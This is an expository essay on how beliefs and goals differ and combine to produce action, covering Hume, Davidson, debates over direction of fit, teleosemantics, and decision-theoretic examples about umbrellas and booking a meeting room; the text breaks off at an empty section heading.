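# Goals and Beliefs: How Two Kinds of Mental State Combine to Produce Action

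## What goals and beliefs are, and why the difference is disputed

Goals and beliefs are the two kinds of mental state that people most often cite when they explain an action. A belief represents how things are, and the agent relies on it in reasoning and planning. A goal represents a state of affairs for the agent to bring about or keep. For example, if a woman picks up an umbrella on her way to work and a neighbour asks why, she may answer that it is going to rain or that she hates getting wet. Either answer will satisfy him, because he will assume the other. Someone who expects rain but enjoys walking in it could leave the umbrella at home, and so could someone who hates getting wet but expects a clear sky.

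Her action also depends on a belief that she would probably never mention, that carrying the umbrella will help keep her dry. Philosophers call this a means-end belief, which is a belief that doing one thing would bring about, or help bring about, another. If she thought the umbrella was full of holes, she would leave it behind.

People use the same pattern to predict one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party that evening. Someone who knows both facts will predict that he will stay away. Someone who knew only that Jay expected Sally to be there could not predict whether he would stay away or arrive early.

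### One content, two attitudes

Beliefs and goals both have a content, which philosophers usually take to be a proposition, something that can be true or false. The woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain, while a farmer in a dry summer wants it to rain and may believe that it won't. The content is the same in both cases, so the difference between a belief and a goal has to lie in the attitude each person takes to it. Believing, suspecting and expecting are one kind of attitude, and desiring, wishing and hoping are another. If it doesn't rain, the woman was mistaken, but the farmer was only unlucky. Philosophers call this contrast a difference in direction of fit, meaning whether the mind or the world should change when the two don't match.

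On a common view, an attitude is a belief or a goal because of its functional role, that is, what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The belief that it will rain typically comes from seeing dark clouds or a forecast. It leads to further beliefs, such as that the streets will be slippery, and to plans that take the rain for granted. The goal of staying dry may come from discomfort or from having an important meeting, and it leads the agent to look for ways to do so.

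"Goal" here means anything philosophers call a desire in the broad sense, which doesn't require a feeling of longing. The woman in the doorway probably feels nothing much about staying dry. Hume described such quiet desires in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). His examples include benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. He wrote that these desires are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation", and he thought that people mistake them for reason because reasoning is just as calm. A desire can also last through long periods when its owner isn't thinking about it, as when someone wants for months to propose to a partner before doing so.

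According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire treats dispositions to act as desire's only essential feature. In the simplest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. That version is too broad, because it implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. The usual fix is to say that a person desires something if she is disposed to take whatever actions *she believes* are likely to bring it about. This definition of desire includes belief, so nobody can infer a person's desires from her behaviour without assuming something about her beliefs.

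Even the repaired version has a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dennis Stampe. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault may, out of nerves, serve that way, though he doesn't want to lose the point. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire by its purpose, since the player's belief does not have the purpose of producing a double fault.

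Other philosophers think feeling is central to desire. Galen Strawson holds that creatures disposed to feel pleasure and displeasure would have desires even if they had no disposition to act. We set his view aside in using the broad sense of "goal", for a practical reason. This report is about how two states combine to produce action, and a state can help produce action whether or not it comes with a feeling.

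### Reason, passion and cause

Hume also gave the classic argument that beliefs cannot produce action by themselves. Reasoning, he argued, either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and neither can motivate action alone. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Similarly, knowing that one thing causes another cannot concern us if we are indifferent to both. The impulse to act has to come from what Hume called a passion, and reasoning only directs that impulse towards the means. He inferred that reason cannot hold a passion back either, because it would need an impulse of its own to do so. He concluded, in his best-known sentence on the subject, that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

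Reason has more influence over the passions than Hume's word "slave" suggests. Hume allowed that a passion can count as unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the agent chooses means that will not work, though in both cases he located the fault in the judgment. When the judgment changes, the passion readily changes with it. If I long for a fruit because I think it delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, the longing stops. Hume therefore accepted that a change of belief can end a desire, but he denied that belief could start an action with no desire present. Philosophers now call a descendant of this claim the Humean theory of motivation. The modern theory is about beliefs, whereas Hume wrote about reason as a faculty, so a person could accept his view of reasoning and still think that some beliefs move people without the help of a desire.

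The modern form of the belief-desire account comes from Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), in which he makes two claims. The first is that an agent's reason for doing something consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair a primary reason. The second claim is that primary reasons cause the actions they explain.

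Davidson supported the first claim with an example. A man comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. He turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally, although he does both with one movement of the finger. His goal and belief explain the difference, because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it, but has no such belief about alerting a burglar.

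The argument for the second claim concerns people who have more than one reason for an action. Suppose the woman wants to stay dry and has also promised to return the umbrella to a colleague. Either pair of belief and desire would justify taking it, yet she may have taken it only because of the promise. Something has to make that true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents the argument that only a causal link can do so, and that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to take the umbrella.

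When Davidson wrote, this was a minority view. Many of his contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. On their view, even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, did not cite a cause of the kneeling. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, recalled one of their main arguments, that causal claims rest on laws and induction, but we usually know why someone acted without either. He granted that explanations by reasons do not essentially involve laws, but denied that this stops them from being causal. His view has been dominant since, though not universal. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, argues that his answer has caused confusion about what reasons for action are, and offers another account of how they explain actions.

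### Degrees of belief and strength of desire

So far we have treated beliefs and desires as things a person either has or lacks, but most decisions also depend on how strong they are. A thirsty man who knows there is a drink in the fridge may stay on the couch, presumably because he wants something else more. The woman with the umbrella may think rain is likely without being sure. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, uses numbers to represent how strongly a person desires something and how confident they are in a belief.

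A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent favours an outcome. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so only comparisons between utilities are meaningful. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

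Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. She gives a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 8 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Then:

Taking the umbrella: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 8 = 8. Leaving it: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.

She takes the umbrella. If every outcome had the same utility for her, the two acts would tie whatever she believed about the weather, which is Hume's point about indifference put in numbers. Her utilities alone don't determine which act she should prefer either, because taking the umbrella is better if it rains and leaving it is better if it doesn't, so she also needs some credence about rain.

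If only her credence in rain changes, falling to 0.1, leaving the umbrella scores 9 and she leaves it. If her credence stays at 0.4 but she minds the rain less, so that getting wet has a utility of 6, leaving it scores 8.4 and she also leaves it. In both cases, a neighbour watching her would see her walk out without an umbrella.

### Why anyone doubts that there are two kinds of state

The belief-desire account is close to common sense, but philosophers still disagree about what sort of thing it is. Petersson (2000) reports in *Belief & Desire* that some regard it as a trivial truth about concepts, while others regard it as a theory of the mind, which might be well supported or might ignore obvious facts about human psychology. Others see it as a useful metaphor, to be judged by how well it predicts. Petersson defends the account but concedes that the distinction between beliefs and desires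 is hard to state in plain terms.

He considers the familiar comparison of beliefs to a map that helps an agent reach destinations set by desire. Travellers choose their destinations, so if desires did the choosing, they would be little agents inside the agent. Replacing the traveller with an automatic pilot, which has a map and a destination programmed into it, avoids this problem. But the map and the destination are then both parts of one steering system, and both make the rudder respond to satellite signals. The comparison no longer shows why there should be two kinds of state rather than one that does both jobs.

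Some theorists accept that goals and beliefs are a single kind of state. In "Minimization of prediction error as a foundation for human values in AI alignment" (GreaterWrong, 2019), Gordon Seidoh Worley sought an account of human values precise enough to help in building AI systems that respect them. He proposed that the brain is, or behaves like, a hierarchy of control systems that work to reduce the error in their predictions, and that "good" and "bad" are names for how the resulting signals feel. On this proposal, one mechanism produces both wanting and predicting.

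Abram Demski, who studies agent foundations (theories of what agents are and how they reason), objected to Worley's theory in a comment headed *We Need To Explain Why Humans Differentiate Goals and Beliefs*. He agreed that people often confuse "should" with "probably is", or "good" with "normal", and that this supports the theory. But he also offered a rival explanation, that people have shaped common practices to be good ones, so what is common and what is good tend to coincide. At other times people do distinguish the two, and Demski asked why they would if they were the same thing.

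Worley said he had no satisfactory answer, but tentatively suggested that people may give goals and beliefs different names because they observe them differently. On this view, people notice goals through outgoing signals that usually produce movement or speech, whereas beliefs stay internal and lead only to mental action. Demski replied that goals and beliefs combine to produce action, so neither is mentally closer to it. He added that predicting something affects a person's plans quite differently from wanting it, which would be odd if goals and beliefs differed only in name.

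Davidson's account gives Demski some support. If a belief and a desire together cause an action, then the woman's belief about the rain and her wish to stay dry are both among the causes of her arm's movement. But the two may still play different roles or be related to the movement in different ways, and Worley could look for a difference there.

Attempts to unify beliefs and goals have continued. Ngo (2026), in *On goal models*, explores the idea that both are generative models, which produce expectations. On this view, beliefs mainly predict observations, and goals mainly "predict" actions. Another essay, *agents as webs of beliefs*, treats actions as a kind of belief. On its account, the belief "I will move my arm" comes true because the nervous system responds to it by moving the arm. In philosophy, *Prediction and Decision* (2026) disputes a related separation, the idea inherited from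 Kant that predicting what one will do and deciding what to do belong to different standpoints that nobody can properly combine. In its main cases, people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

The exchange between Worley and Demski leaves three questions open. What does a goal do inside an agent that a belief with the same content does not? Is either closer to action than the other? And if a woman leaves home without an umbrella, how can her neighbour tell whether she expects a dry day or doesn't mind the rain?

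## How beliefs and goals respond when they do not match the world

Most attempts to explain direction of fit start from what would or should happen when a belief turns out to be false, like the woman's belief about the rain, or when a desire is not met, like the farmer's.

### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in her book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, their lists will match. But suppose the shopper has butter on his list and comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

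Philosophers have since taken the detective's list as a model of belief and the shopper's as a model of desire. Miracchi and Carter's *Refitting the Mirrors* describes and criticises the view that beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires, so that each state mirrors the other. Anscombe's own example is narrower, because the shopper's list expresses an intention (or an order, if his wife wrote it), and the mistake is in his performance. But nobody has performed badly when the farmer's field stays dry. The story shows how a record differs from an instruction, but it doesn't explain what corresponds to that difference inside a person.

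### Smith's test

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith described how beliefs and desires respond to perception without using words such as "mistake" and "ought". He held that a belief tends to disappear when the believer has a perception whose content contradicts it. A desire tends to endure when the content of a perception is that the desired state does not obtain, and it disposes the person to bring that state about. A woman who believes that the hall floor is dry will stop believing it when she sees a puddle, but if she wants the floor to be dry, she will go on wanting it and fetch a mop. Smith presented this as a rough statement of one part of the difference between the functional roles of belief and desire.

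*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp 2001) points out that Smith needed the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not-p". Saying that someone perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, so an account that used this kind of perceiving would explain belief in terms of belief. A perception with the content that the road is wet requires only that the road look wet to her, and she may distrust how it looks. Drivers on hot, dry roads often see what look like puddles ahead, and an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith's account is therefore circular if the contrary state is or involves a belief, and it gives the wrong result in cases like the driver's if that state is only an appearance.

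Sobel and Copp considered two ways Smith could avoid the dilemma. He could require that the person take the appearance as evidence for not-p, but that means believing that it counts in favour of not-p. Alternatively, he could leave the contrary state unspecified and say that only beliefs give way to other states with the content that not-p. This might work if the mind contained only beliefs and desires, because people often want to visit Paris and also want not to, without losing either desire. But an intention to visit Paris tends to give way to a new desire not to go, and an intention is not obviously a belief. A desire to see Paris also tends to fade in someone who becomes content with never having seen it.

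One reply is that a thing can have a tendency without showing it. Sugar is soluble, although it won't dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. Perhaps the driver's belief has a tendency to disappear, but her experience of hot roads blocks it. Law (2007) rejects this reply in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion. A teacher draws two parallel lines, measures them to make sure they are equal, and adds the marks at the ends that make them look unequal. He still believes they are equal, and Law sees no reason to think this belief has any tendency to disappear.

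Law may dismiss the reply too quickly. The teacher would probably have believed his eyes if he had not measured the lines, so the measurement does seem to protect his belief that they are equal. But it does so through another belief, that the lines measured the same. Smith would have to add that a belief tends to give way *unless the person has other beliefs that discredit the perception*, which makes the account circular again.

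How much the circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Lloyd Humberstone did not think anyone was offering an analysis of belief here. If he was right, mentioning belief does no harm. Sobel and Copp think Smith was offering one, since he set out to say what a desire is. A functionalist could also define beliefs, desires and perceptions together, by their relations to one another and to action, much as we explain "buyer" and "seller" together. A belief's tendency to yield to contrary perceptions would then be one part of a long definition. Sobel and Copp leave room for such a theory, and deny only that direction of fit could distinguish beliefs from desires by itself.

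### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Sobel and Copp also gave counterexamples. Fred is sure it won't rain, and he remains sure when he sees enormous black clouds approaching, though he agrees that it looks like rain. Nicole grants that the existence of evil makes it appear that there is no God, but her faith is unshaken. If Smith's test were correct, it seems that Fred and Nicole would only wish for these things, not believe them. Law adds people who feel sure they will fall from a high place even though they can see that it is solid, and patients whose delusions resist all correction. He also argues that Smith can't reply that *most* beliefs give way, because if some beliefs had no tendency to give way, something else would make them beliefs, and Smith was supposed to identify what makes a state a belief.

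Fred's case is the easiest for Smith to explain. Fred may have a tendency to change his mind when he sees dark clouds, but something stronger, such as his trust in a forecast, may outweigh it. Dark clouds are also only a sign of rain, and he will presumably change his mind once he is standing in the rain. Nicole's case is harder because it isn't clear that anything she could see or hear would have the content that God does not exist. Smith could say that his test doesn't apply to her belief, but then the test can't be what makes her state a belief. Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs, but doubting this because delusions fail Smith's test assumes that the test is right.

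A further counterexample concerns necessary truths, which could not have been false. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would tend to weaken his conviction. A defender can point out that the problem comes from certainty rather than necessity. It is also a necessary truth that 17 × 24 = 408, but someone who had worked this out in her head would probably drop the belief if a calculator showed 418. This reply covers most of mathematics but not Jim's conviction, which is clearly a belief.

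The last case is a desire that does not last. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but she stops wanting this when they start to lose. It would be absurd to conclude that she never wanted them to win and only believed that they would. Sobel and Copp argue that even if what Sue really wants is to support whichever team wins, she can satisfy this desire only by forming a real desire that a particular team win, and that second desire is the one that disappears.

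Smith suggested that people reveal some awkward desires by being willing to buy lottery tickets whose prize is the desired outcome. This doesn't help with Sue, because she wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a contest, and a lottery that awarded them the win would not give her that.

People other than fickle fans also adapt their desires to the facts. Law cites a report by the economist Amartya Sen that women in India typically rated their own health more highly than men did, though by outside measures they were no healthier. Sen thought they had grown content with poor health because they knew they had less access to care. Law takes this to mean that they no longer desired health care. If he is right, then persisting despite disappointment is common among desires but not essential to them. The examples do not contradict the other half of Smith's description of desire, since Sue may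 have cheered for the 49ers for as long as she wanted them to win.

### Requirements instead of tendencies

Fred's belief may survive contrary evidence, but perhaps it should not. Normative versions of direction of fit replace Smith's tendencies with requirements of this kind. Archer's summary of the idea in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit* comes from Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979). Platts, who was setting out the view without endorsing it, called falsity "a decisive failing" in a belief and wrote that we should discard false beliefs. On this view, a desire has not failed just because its content is unrealised, and the world, "crudely", should change to fit it. John Searle puts a similar idea in terms of responsibility. As Kissine (2007) reports his view, the subject is responsible for the mismatch when a belief is false, and the world is responsible when a desire goes unmet, at least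 from the subject's viewpoint.

This account handles the counterexamples better than Smith's test does. If Fred is wrong about the rain, he ought to change his mind, however stubborn he is. Jim's belief would be defective if it were false, even though it can't be false. Sue made no mistake in wanting a losing team to win, whether or not she kept wanting it.

Because of illusions, the claim that beliefs ought to yield to contrary perceptions needs a small qualification. The teacher ought to go on believing that his lines are equal even though they look unequal. Law suggests that beliefs ought to yield to perceptions that are accurate, or that we have no independent reason to doubt. He accepts this, but thinks it amounts to the familiar advice to proportion belief to the evidence.

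The requirement for desire is harder to state. If a man wants to kill his neighbour, nobody thinks the world should change to suit him. Gregory (2012) defends a normative account in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, and Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes a weaker formula of Gregory's. It says that a state is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, the state gives its owner a "subjective reason" to make it the case. Roughly, a subjective reason is one that depends on the person's own outlook, and it may be a very bad reason by any other standard. Critics could still deny that the would-be killer has any reason at all.

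Nick Zangwill's 1998 version concerns how mental states rationalise one another, that is, make one another reasonable to have. A state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would rationalise it, and a desire that p only if it would, by itself, rationalise an intention to bring p about. Sobel and Copp reply that the driver's experience of a puddle rationalises nothing if she distrusts it, so Zangwill, like Smith, has difficulty saying what kind of experience he means. A requirement that relates beliefs directly to the facts would avoid this difficulty, but it would assume that beliefs can be true whereas desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference that direction of fit was meant to explain.

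Sobel and Copp also think that normative accounts get the order of explanation backwards. They argue that beliefs should track the world because of some non-normative fact about what beliefs are, just as murder is wrong because of other facts about the killing. A defender could answer that rules make some things what they are. A chess piece is a bishop because of how the rules allow it to move, and no fact about the wood explains why it should move diagonally. But people didn't make up the rules for belief as they did the rules of chess, so the comparison would be more persuasive if Zangwill could say where the rules for belief come from.

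Archer raises a different problem. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the office door is shut represents it as shut, as a believer does, but she doesn't need to drop the assumption if the door is open. The same is true of fantasies. If direction of fit is about whether the mental state or the world should change when the two don't match, assumptions don't have the same direction of fit as beliefs, although most philosophers who use the term think they do.

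Archer's solution is to separate an attitude's aim from its direction of fit. Beliefs aim at truth, which is why they are open to correction. Their direction of fit lies in the inferences they support. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", we can infer that Professor Smith is away. We cannot infer this if we replace the first sentence with the command "Shut the office door!", and on Archer's view a desire that the door be shut is like the command. This account groups beliefs with assumptions and separates both from desires, without mentioning perceptions. But direction of fit alone does not define belief, because Archer needs the aim of truth to distinguish beliefs from assumptions.

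### Background intentions

In a 1992 article, Humberstone argued that the requirements come from the person's own background intentions. On his account, someone who believes that p intends not to believe p if p is false, and someone who wants p intends that p be the case, given that she wants it. These intentions are part of what makes the first state a belief and the second a desire.

The account works well for stubborn people. Fred has no intention of believing falsehoods, but he doesn't think this belief is false. The same is true of Jim, and Sue can have the relevant intention for as long as she supports the 49ers. The account doesn't involve perceptions, so the dilemma about them doesn't arise.

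Humberstone's account of desire is too strong for desires that people disown, since a smoker who hates his craving wants a cigarette without intending to have one. His account of belief also seems too demanding, since a young child can presumably believe that there is a biscuit in the tin before she can form intentions about her own beliefs. The analysis is also circular, though in a different way from Smith's. It explains the direction of fit of beliefs in terms of intentions, which have the opposite direction of fit because the world is supposed to match them. Gregory argues that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem similar to the standard objection to Smith's.

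### Biological purpose

Sobel and Copp wanted a non-normative difference that would explain why beliefs and desires are subject to different norms. Biological function is one candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that teleological theories usually identify a thing's function with what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning, even though nobody made a rule that hearts must pump.

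*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) calls a representation "directive" if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they produce the condition it represents, as a blueprint guides builders. Desires are directive in this sense even though most of them may never be satisfied, because a thing can have a function that it seldom performs. The eyeblink reflex, for example, often goes off many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Even a desire to square the circle can have the function of bringing about its own fulfilment, though nobody could fulfil it.

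On this theory, beliefs are descriptive. Suppose a woman believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help satisfy her desire to stay dry only if the umbrella is there, but it isn't the belief's function to put it there. The belief must be true for the rest of the system to work the way it was selected to work.

David Papineau defends a similar view in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. He argues that causes alone don't identify what a state represents. A plastic ice cream or a hologram can cause the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you, but the belief isn't about plastic or holograms. Likewise, a desire has many unintended effects that it isn't a desire for. On his view, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect the desire has the purpose of producing, and a belief's truth condition is the condition the belief has the purpose of accompanying.

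He adds that a belief's function is to help produce whatever results the accompanying desires are for, and that beliefs have no results of their own. Desires vary because different results benefit an organism at different times, and beliefs vary because different means lead to those results.

One objection is that some beliefs may be useful when false. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe before a battle that they won't be hurt, so that they don't flinch. Papineau distinguishes this special purpose from the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to help satisfy desires. He imagines a coward, Cuthbert, who would much rather stay unscratched than win. If someone falsely convinces Cuthbert that he is safe and he joins the fight, his belief serves the special purpose, but it would have to be true for him to get what he wants.

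The biological account avoids more of the objections than its rivals do. Fred's belief and the delusions can be failures of a system whose purpose is to produce true beliefs. Sue's desire is for a 49ers victory, however briefly the desire lasts. Smith's dilemma doesn't arise, because the account doesn't define beliefs and desires by how they respond to contrary perceptions. Jim's belief is still a problem, because 2 + 2 = 4 whatever else is true. Every belief accompanies that condition, so it is hard to see how selection could have favoured one belief for accompanying it. The account also makes the nature of a state depend on its history, so a perfect copy of a person that came together by chance would at first have no beliefs or desires. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

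Later work has tried to state the biological contrast more precisely. In *Descriptive and Directive Representation*, Nicholas Shea observes that there would be no point in producing a directive representation if its condition already held, whereas the point of a descriptive one is that its condition does hold, or probably will by the time the organism acts. The claim about directive representations applies even to goals of keeping things as they are. The woman leaving home is already dry when she forms the goal of staying dry, but she wants to be dry for her whole walk, and that condition doesn't hold yet.

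Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a state that shapes behaviour a representation. The squeezing of the heart reliably distributes oxygen, but it would be strange to call it a command to do so. Ward proposes that a directive representation contributes to an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. The goal of staying dry passes this test, since it can lead someone to take an umbrella, call a taxi or wait indoors.

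Philosophers dispute whether the theory distinguishes descriptive from directive states. Millikan holds that the simplest representations, such as bee dances, are both descriptive and directive. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that combining this claim with the core of the theory makes every representation both.

### What remains of the contrast

John Milliken (not Ruth Millikan) recommends giving up the direction-of-fit metaphor. He argues in *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) that it leads philosophers to look for a single fundamental contrast between belief and desire, when the two states play roles too complex for there to be one. Sobel and Copp nearly agree, and expect any successful account to draw on several differences, including the inferences that each state supports.

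Any one version of direction of fit also seems unlikely to do everything philosophers have wanted from the idea. Smith used it to argue for the Humean theory of motivation. For that argument to work, it must separate beliefs from desires, link desires to action, and show that no belief could have the same link. Smith's own version builds the link to action into the definition of desire, but it misclassifies Sue's case. The normative versions classify her case correctly, but they define a state by a requirement on it, which does not establish what the state causes.

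The versions share an idea, roughly Anscombe's, that beliefs and desires differ in what counts as an error and in what corrects a mismatch with the world. Suppose a man believes there is milk in the fridge, opens the door and finds none. If he buys some, there will be milk in the fridge, but he was still wrong when he opened the door. If he wanted there to be milk, he made no error, and buying some gives him what he wanted. He could instead stop wanting it, which would end the mismatch without satisfying the desire. None of the counterexamples undermines this difference between beliefs and desires.

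Law argues that the difference does not affect whether a belief can motivate. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you managed it, the evidence would give you a reason to drop the belief and the money would give you a reason to keep it. These are different kinds of reason, so you can have both without contradiction. Law infers that a single state could be subject to the norms of evidence, as beliefs are, and also to the practical and moral norms that govern desires.

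The pixie belief is not an example of such a state, because the money gives you no reason to make pixies march. But the Humean argument requires such a state to be impossible, and a difference in how we correct beliefs and desires doesn't show that it is. The man with the empty fridge was wrong about the fridge whether he went to the shop because he wanted milk or because he believed he ought to have some ready for his guests.

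## Relying on something and acting to secure it: the two roles in planning

Demski told Worley that predicting and wanting have different effects on plans. People who predict A tend to consider only the cases where A is true, and they may plan actions that depend on it. People who want A are very aware of the cases where A is false, and they act to make sure of A. This is one reason why listeners ask speakers to clarify. If Alice says something that could mean either that A is true or that she would like it to be, Bob needs to know which she meant, because he might rely on A in the first case and try to bring it about in the second.

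We will call these two ways of treating A *relying* on it and *securing* it. A small example makes the contrast exact.

### Booking a room

Maria wants to hold a meeting in a certain room on Thursday. The meeting is worth v to her if the room is free and 0 if it isn't, and her credence that it will be free is p. If she just turns up, her expected utility is pv. Booking the room takes time and trouble that lower her utility by c, but it makes certain that the room will be free, so her utility is v − c. Booking is better when (1 − p)v, the amount she expects to lose by turning up without a booking, is greater than c.

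If booking costs 1, three cases show how the choice depends on both numbers:

| Credence that the room is free | Value of the meeting | Turning up | Booking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | Turn up |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 9 | Book |
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 39 | Book |

When her credence falls from 0.95 to 0.5, Maria stops relying on the room and books it. She also books it if her credence stays at 0.95 but the meeting becomes four times as important. Either less confidence or more desire can lead her to secure the room instead of relying on it, so, as with the umbrella, an onlooker couldn't tell from her booking which had changed.

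Weather forecasters use the same rule. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L in bad weather. If C is a tenth of L, they should take precautions whenever the forecast probability of bad weather is above 0.1. Maria's first two cases have the same ratio, so she should book whenever she thinks the chance of finding the room occupied is above 0.1.

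Demski's description needs one qualification, because people often want what they also expect. Maria wants the room to be free just as much in the first case as in the second, but in the first she does nothing to secure it. A person can therefore want A while relying on it, but relying on A removes any reason to secure it. If Maria treats it as settled that the room will be free, turning up is worth 10 and booking is worth 9, so booking looks like a waste of effort.

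### When someone counts as relying

Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, proposed a test for belief. Roughly, a person believes something if assuming it to be true would not change any of her preferences among the available options she takes seriously. In the first case, Maria prefers turning up, by 9.5 to 9. Assuming the room is free, she still prefers it, by 10 to 9, so she passes. In the third case, she prefers booking, by 39 to 38, but assuming the room is free, she would prefer turning up, by 40 to 39. She therefore fails, though her credence is 0.95 in both cases.

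Weatherson uses an imagined bet to show why only the options open to a person should count in judging what they believe. The bet costs him a penny if a statue doesn't wave back at him and gives him eternal life in paradise if it does. He would take it, but he would decline if he assumed that the statue wouldn't wave. If such bets counted, almost nobody would believe anything about statues. But nobody is offering him the bet, and in the choices he does have, he has already taken into account that statues don't wave.

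It may seem odd that Maria loses a belief about a room because her meeting has become more important. One could say instead that she still believes the room will be free but no longer relies on it. On the view Weatherson rejects, a belief is any credence above some fixed number, so the importance of the meeting would not affect whether Maria believes the room will be free. That view also requires choosing a number, and he argues that any choice would be arbitrary.

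Weatherson later changed his account. A test based on preferences uses the results of a person's reasoning, but in *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) argues that what matters is what the person reasons from. Two baseball fans, Sully and Mack, can each choose between a bet that pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year and one that pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that the $60 bet can't do worse and chooses it. Mack wonders whether it was really 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely, and chooses the same bet, but he doesn't take the 2004 result as given, as Sully does.

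This is closer to what Demski described, since Sully considers only cases in which the Red Sox won in 2004. It also means we can't tell from the numbers alone whether Maria relies on the room in the first case. If she works out that 9.5 is more than 9, she is taking a good risk. If it never occurs to her that the room might be occupied, she is relying on it in the full sense. She might keep relying on it even when the meeting is worth 40. On Weatherson's later view, that would be irrational, but she would still have the belief.

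### Preparing for failure

Maria could also ask a café next door to hold a table. Suppose a meeting is worth 10 to her in the room and 8 in the café, and that asking takes 0.5 off this value, whereas booking the room takes off 1. Holding a table is better than just turning up if the chance that the room is occupied, multiplied by 8, is more than 0.5. It is better than booking if that chance, multiplied by the difference of 2 between the venues, is less than 0.5, the extra amount that booking takes off. She should therefore turn up if her credence that the room will be free is above about 0.94, book if it is below 0.75, and hold a table if it is in between. At 0.8, for example, holding a table is worth 9.1, booking 9 and turning up 8.

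In general, a fallback that costs f and is worth u is the best choice when (1 − p)u is greater than f and (1 − p)(v − u) is less than c − f. It needs to cost little and be nearly as good as the original. If the café meeting were worth only 5, holding a table would not be the best choice at any credence.

Because Maria wants a good meeting, she has thought about what happens if the room is occupied. Holding a table makes that outcome less bad but no less likely, and she can do it without assuming the room will be free. Economists call reducing the size of a loss self-insurance, and reducing its chance self-protection.

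Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, built a planning method for the US Army around similar distinctions. Planners list the assumptions behind an existing plan and ask which could fail. They look for "shaping actions", meant to control whether an assumption holds, and "hedging actions", which prepare the organisation in case it fails. They also choose "signposts", events that would show that an assumption is becoming more likely to fail. To find hedging actions, planners have to suppose that an assumption has already failed and plan again from there.

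Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the method with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The host can phone ahead for a table, which is a shaping action, and arrange to borrow a neighbour's car in case his own breaks down, which is a hedging action. He can't do much about the weather except watch the forecast. He may also have assumed, without noticing, that his guest likes seafood. Such an assumption is easy to miss because someone who takes it as given doesn't consider the cases in which it is false.

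### A decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram that separates what an agent expects from what it wants. Maria's tree starts at a choice point with three branches, for turning up, booking and holding a table. The first and third lead to chance points, where the tree divides again according to whether the room is free. Each branch from a chance point has a credence, and every path through the tree ends in a utility.

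She works backwards through the tree. At each chance point she averages the utilities that follow, weighted by her credences, and at each choice point she takes the branch with the highest score. With a credence of 0.8, the chance point after turning up gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The chance point after holding a table gets 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 9.1, because the café lowers her utility by 0.5 whether or not she needs it. Booking leads straight to a utility of 9.

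If she hears that another team often uses the room on Thursdays, she changes her credences but not her utilities. If her meeting turns into a job interview, she does the reverse. Either change can alter what she does, but the two affect her other decisions differently. The news about the other team also matters if she was thinking of eating lunch there. The importance of the interview doesn't make the room any better for lunch, but it may lead her to print the candidate's CV and turn off her phone.

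### A planner that learns as it goes

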